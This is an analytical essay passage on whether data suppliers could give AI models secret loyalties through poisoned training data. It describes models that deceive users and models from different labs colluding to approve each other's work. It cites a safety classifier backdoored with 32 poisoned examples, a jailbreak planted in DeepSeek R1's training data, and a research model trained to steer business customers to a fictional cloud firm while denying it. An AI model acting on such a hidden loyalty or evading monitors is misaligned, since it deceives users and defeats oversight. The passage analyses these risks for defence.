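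The main objection to this last premise is that other safeguards would limit what a disloyal model could do. Banerjee argues that one attacker is unlikely to compromise every laboratory, so a customer could have models from different companies check each other's work. He makes an exception for an attacker who can compromise all of them. A supplier that sells to several laboratories is closer to having that ability than almost any insider. If three laboratories trained on the same tampered data, their models might share a loyalty and approve each other's work. No experiment described here has tested this, and differences between the laboratories' training methods might prevent it.

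Developers can also monitor a model's actions as it works. Kwon and colleagues say that good monitoring could restrict a disloyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. But they cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful content. A laboratory that buys the training data for its monitors from the same supplier could therefore lose both protections.

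### The sceptical case

One objection to the whole argument is that a supplier caught altering a major customer's data would probably lose far more business than Scale did over its conflict of interest. Mercor depends so heavily on foundation model developers that a proven attack could ruin it, and lawsuits would follow.

Fear of exposure doesn't always stop companies. Banerjee and Aarne mention Volkswagen, which cheated emissions tests and agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the resulting claims. This fear is also a weaker deterrent for a single employee, or for a state that has forced the supplier to cooperate. A state or an ambitious individual has more use for a secret loyalty than an ordinary company.

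Laboratories also do a lot of their own training and testing. They combine data from several sources, which dilutes each supplier's influence. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that laboratories check purchased data less carefully than text from the internet, but they give no measurements. An outside supplier also can't easily test the attack beforehand, because it doesn't know the rest of the data or the training method. It might not learn whether the attack worked until the model is released.

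Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of attackers because anyone with access to a laboratory's data could make more money, with less skill, by stealing it or demanding a ransom than by steering a model. They consider an attacker who buys certain shares and then makes models too optimistic about them. The attacker would have to predict how much traders would rely on the models, and regulators might notice the trades. The 2026 attacks on LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning fit this argument, since the attackers stole credentials and did not tamper with training. The argument is a good reason to expect few attacks for profit, but it has little bearing on attackers who want power.

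There is also no publicly known case of a provider giving a customer's model a secret loyalty. The nearest real incident that Banerjee and Aarne describe involved an outsider, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories. That text became part of DeepSeek R1's training data and gave users a way around the model's safety measures.

A successful attack would be hard to discover, so the lack of a known case is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a provider has already carried out such an attack. If the public had a 90% chance of hearing about it, hearing nothing should reduce the estimate to about 1%. If the public had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 8%. However, the difficulty of discovering an attack isn't evidence that one has happened.

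A catastrophe is possible, but the argument for it is speculative. Its first premise has the most support, and the premise that a provider could instill a broad loyalty that survives later training has the least.

### Likelier harms

Less ambitious attacks don't need all five premises. This table compares them, using judgements based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

| Harm | What the provider has to achieve | Who might gain | How the customer might notice |
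|---|---|---|---|
| Biased recommendations | A preference on one subject | The provider, its owner or a partner | Tests on the provider's own interests |
| Weakened safety | Fewer refusals, perhaps only after a trigger | Someone who wants to misuse the model | Safety tests, unless there is a trigger |
| Sabotage of a competitor | Worse results on valuable tasks | A rival with a stake in the provider | Ordinary performance tests |
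| Catastrophe through a secret loyalty | A broad, hidden aim that lasts | A state or a small group seeking power | Audits, data screening and monitoring |

Biased recommendations are probably the most attractive option for a commercial provider. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), researchers trained a model to steer business customers who asked about graphics processors towards renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company. The model denied this when asked. It behaved like the original with free users, so a buyer who tried it on a free account would have seen nothing unusual. The researchers built the model to test a method for detecting deception, but a real cloud company that also trained models would have a financial reason to build one like it.

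Sabotage is easier to notice. Banerjee and Aarne expect standard tests to reveal a general loss of ability. A rival could avoid detection by damaging only a narrow skill, such as work in one programming language.

Political bias is more serious because it could reach so many people. But Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying way to make a model serve an attacker, since auditors can find it by asking the model many questions on sensitive subjects. They add that auditors would still have to agree on what a neutral answer looks like. A provider could defend a small bias as an honest difference of opinion, and might do so for years without anyone proving otherwise.
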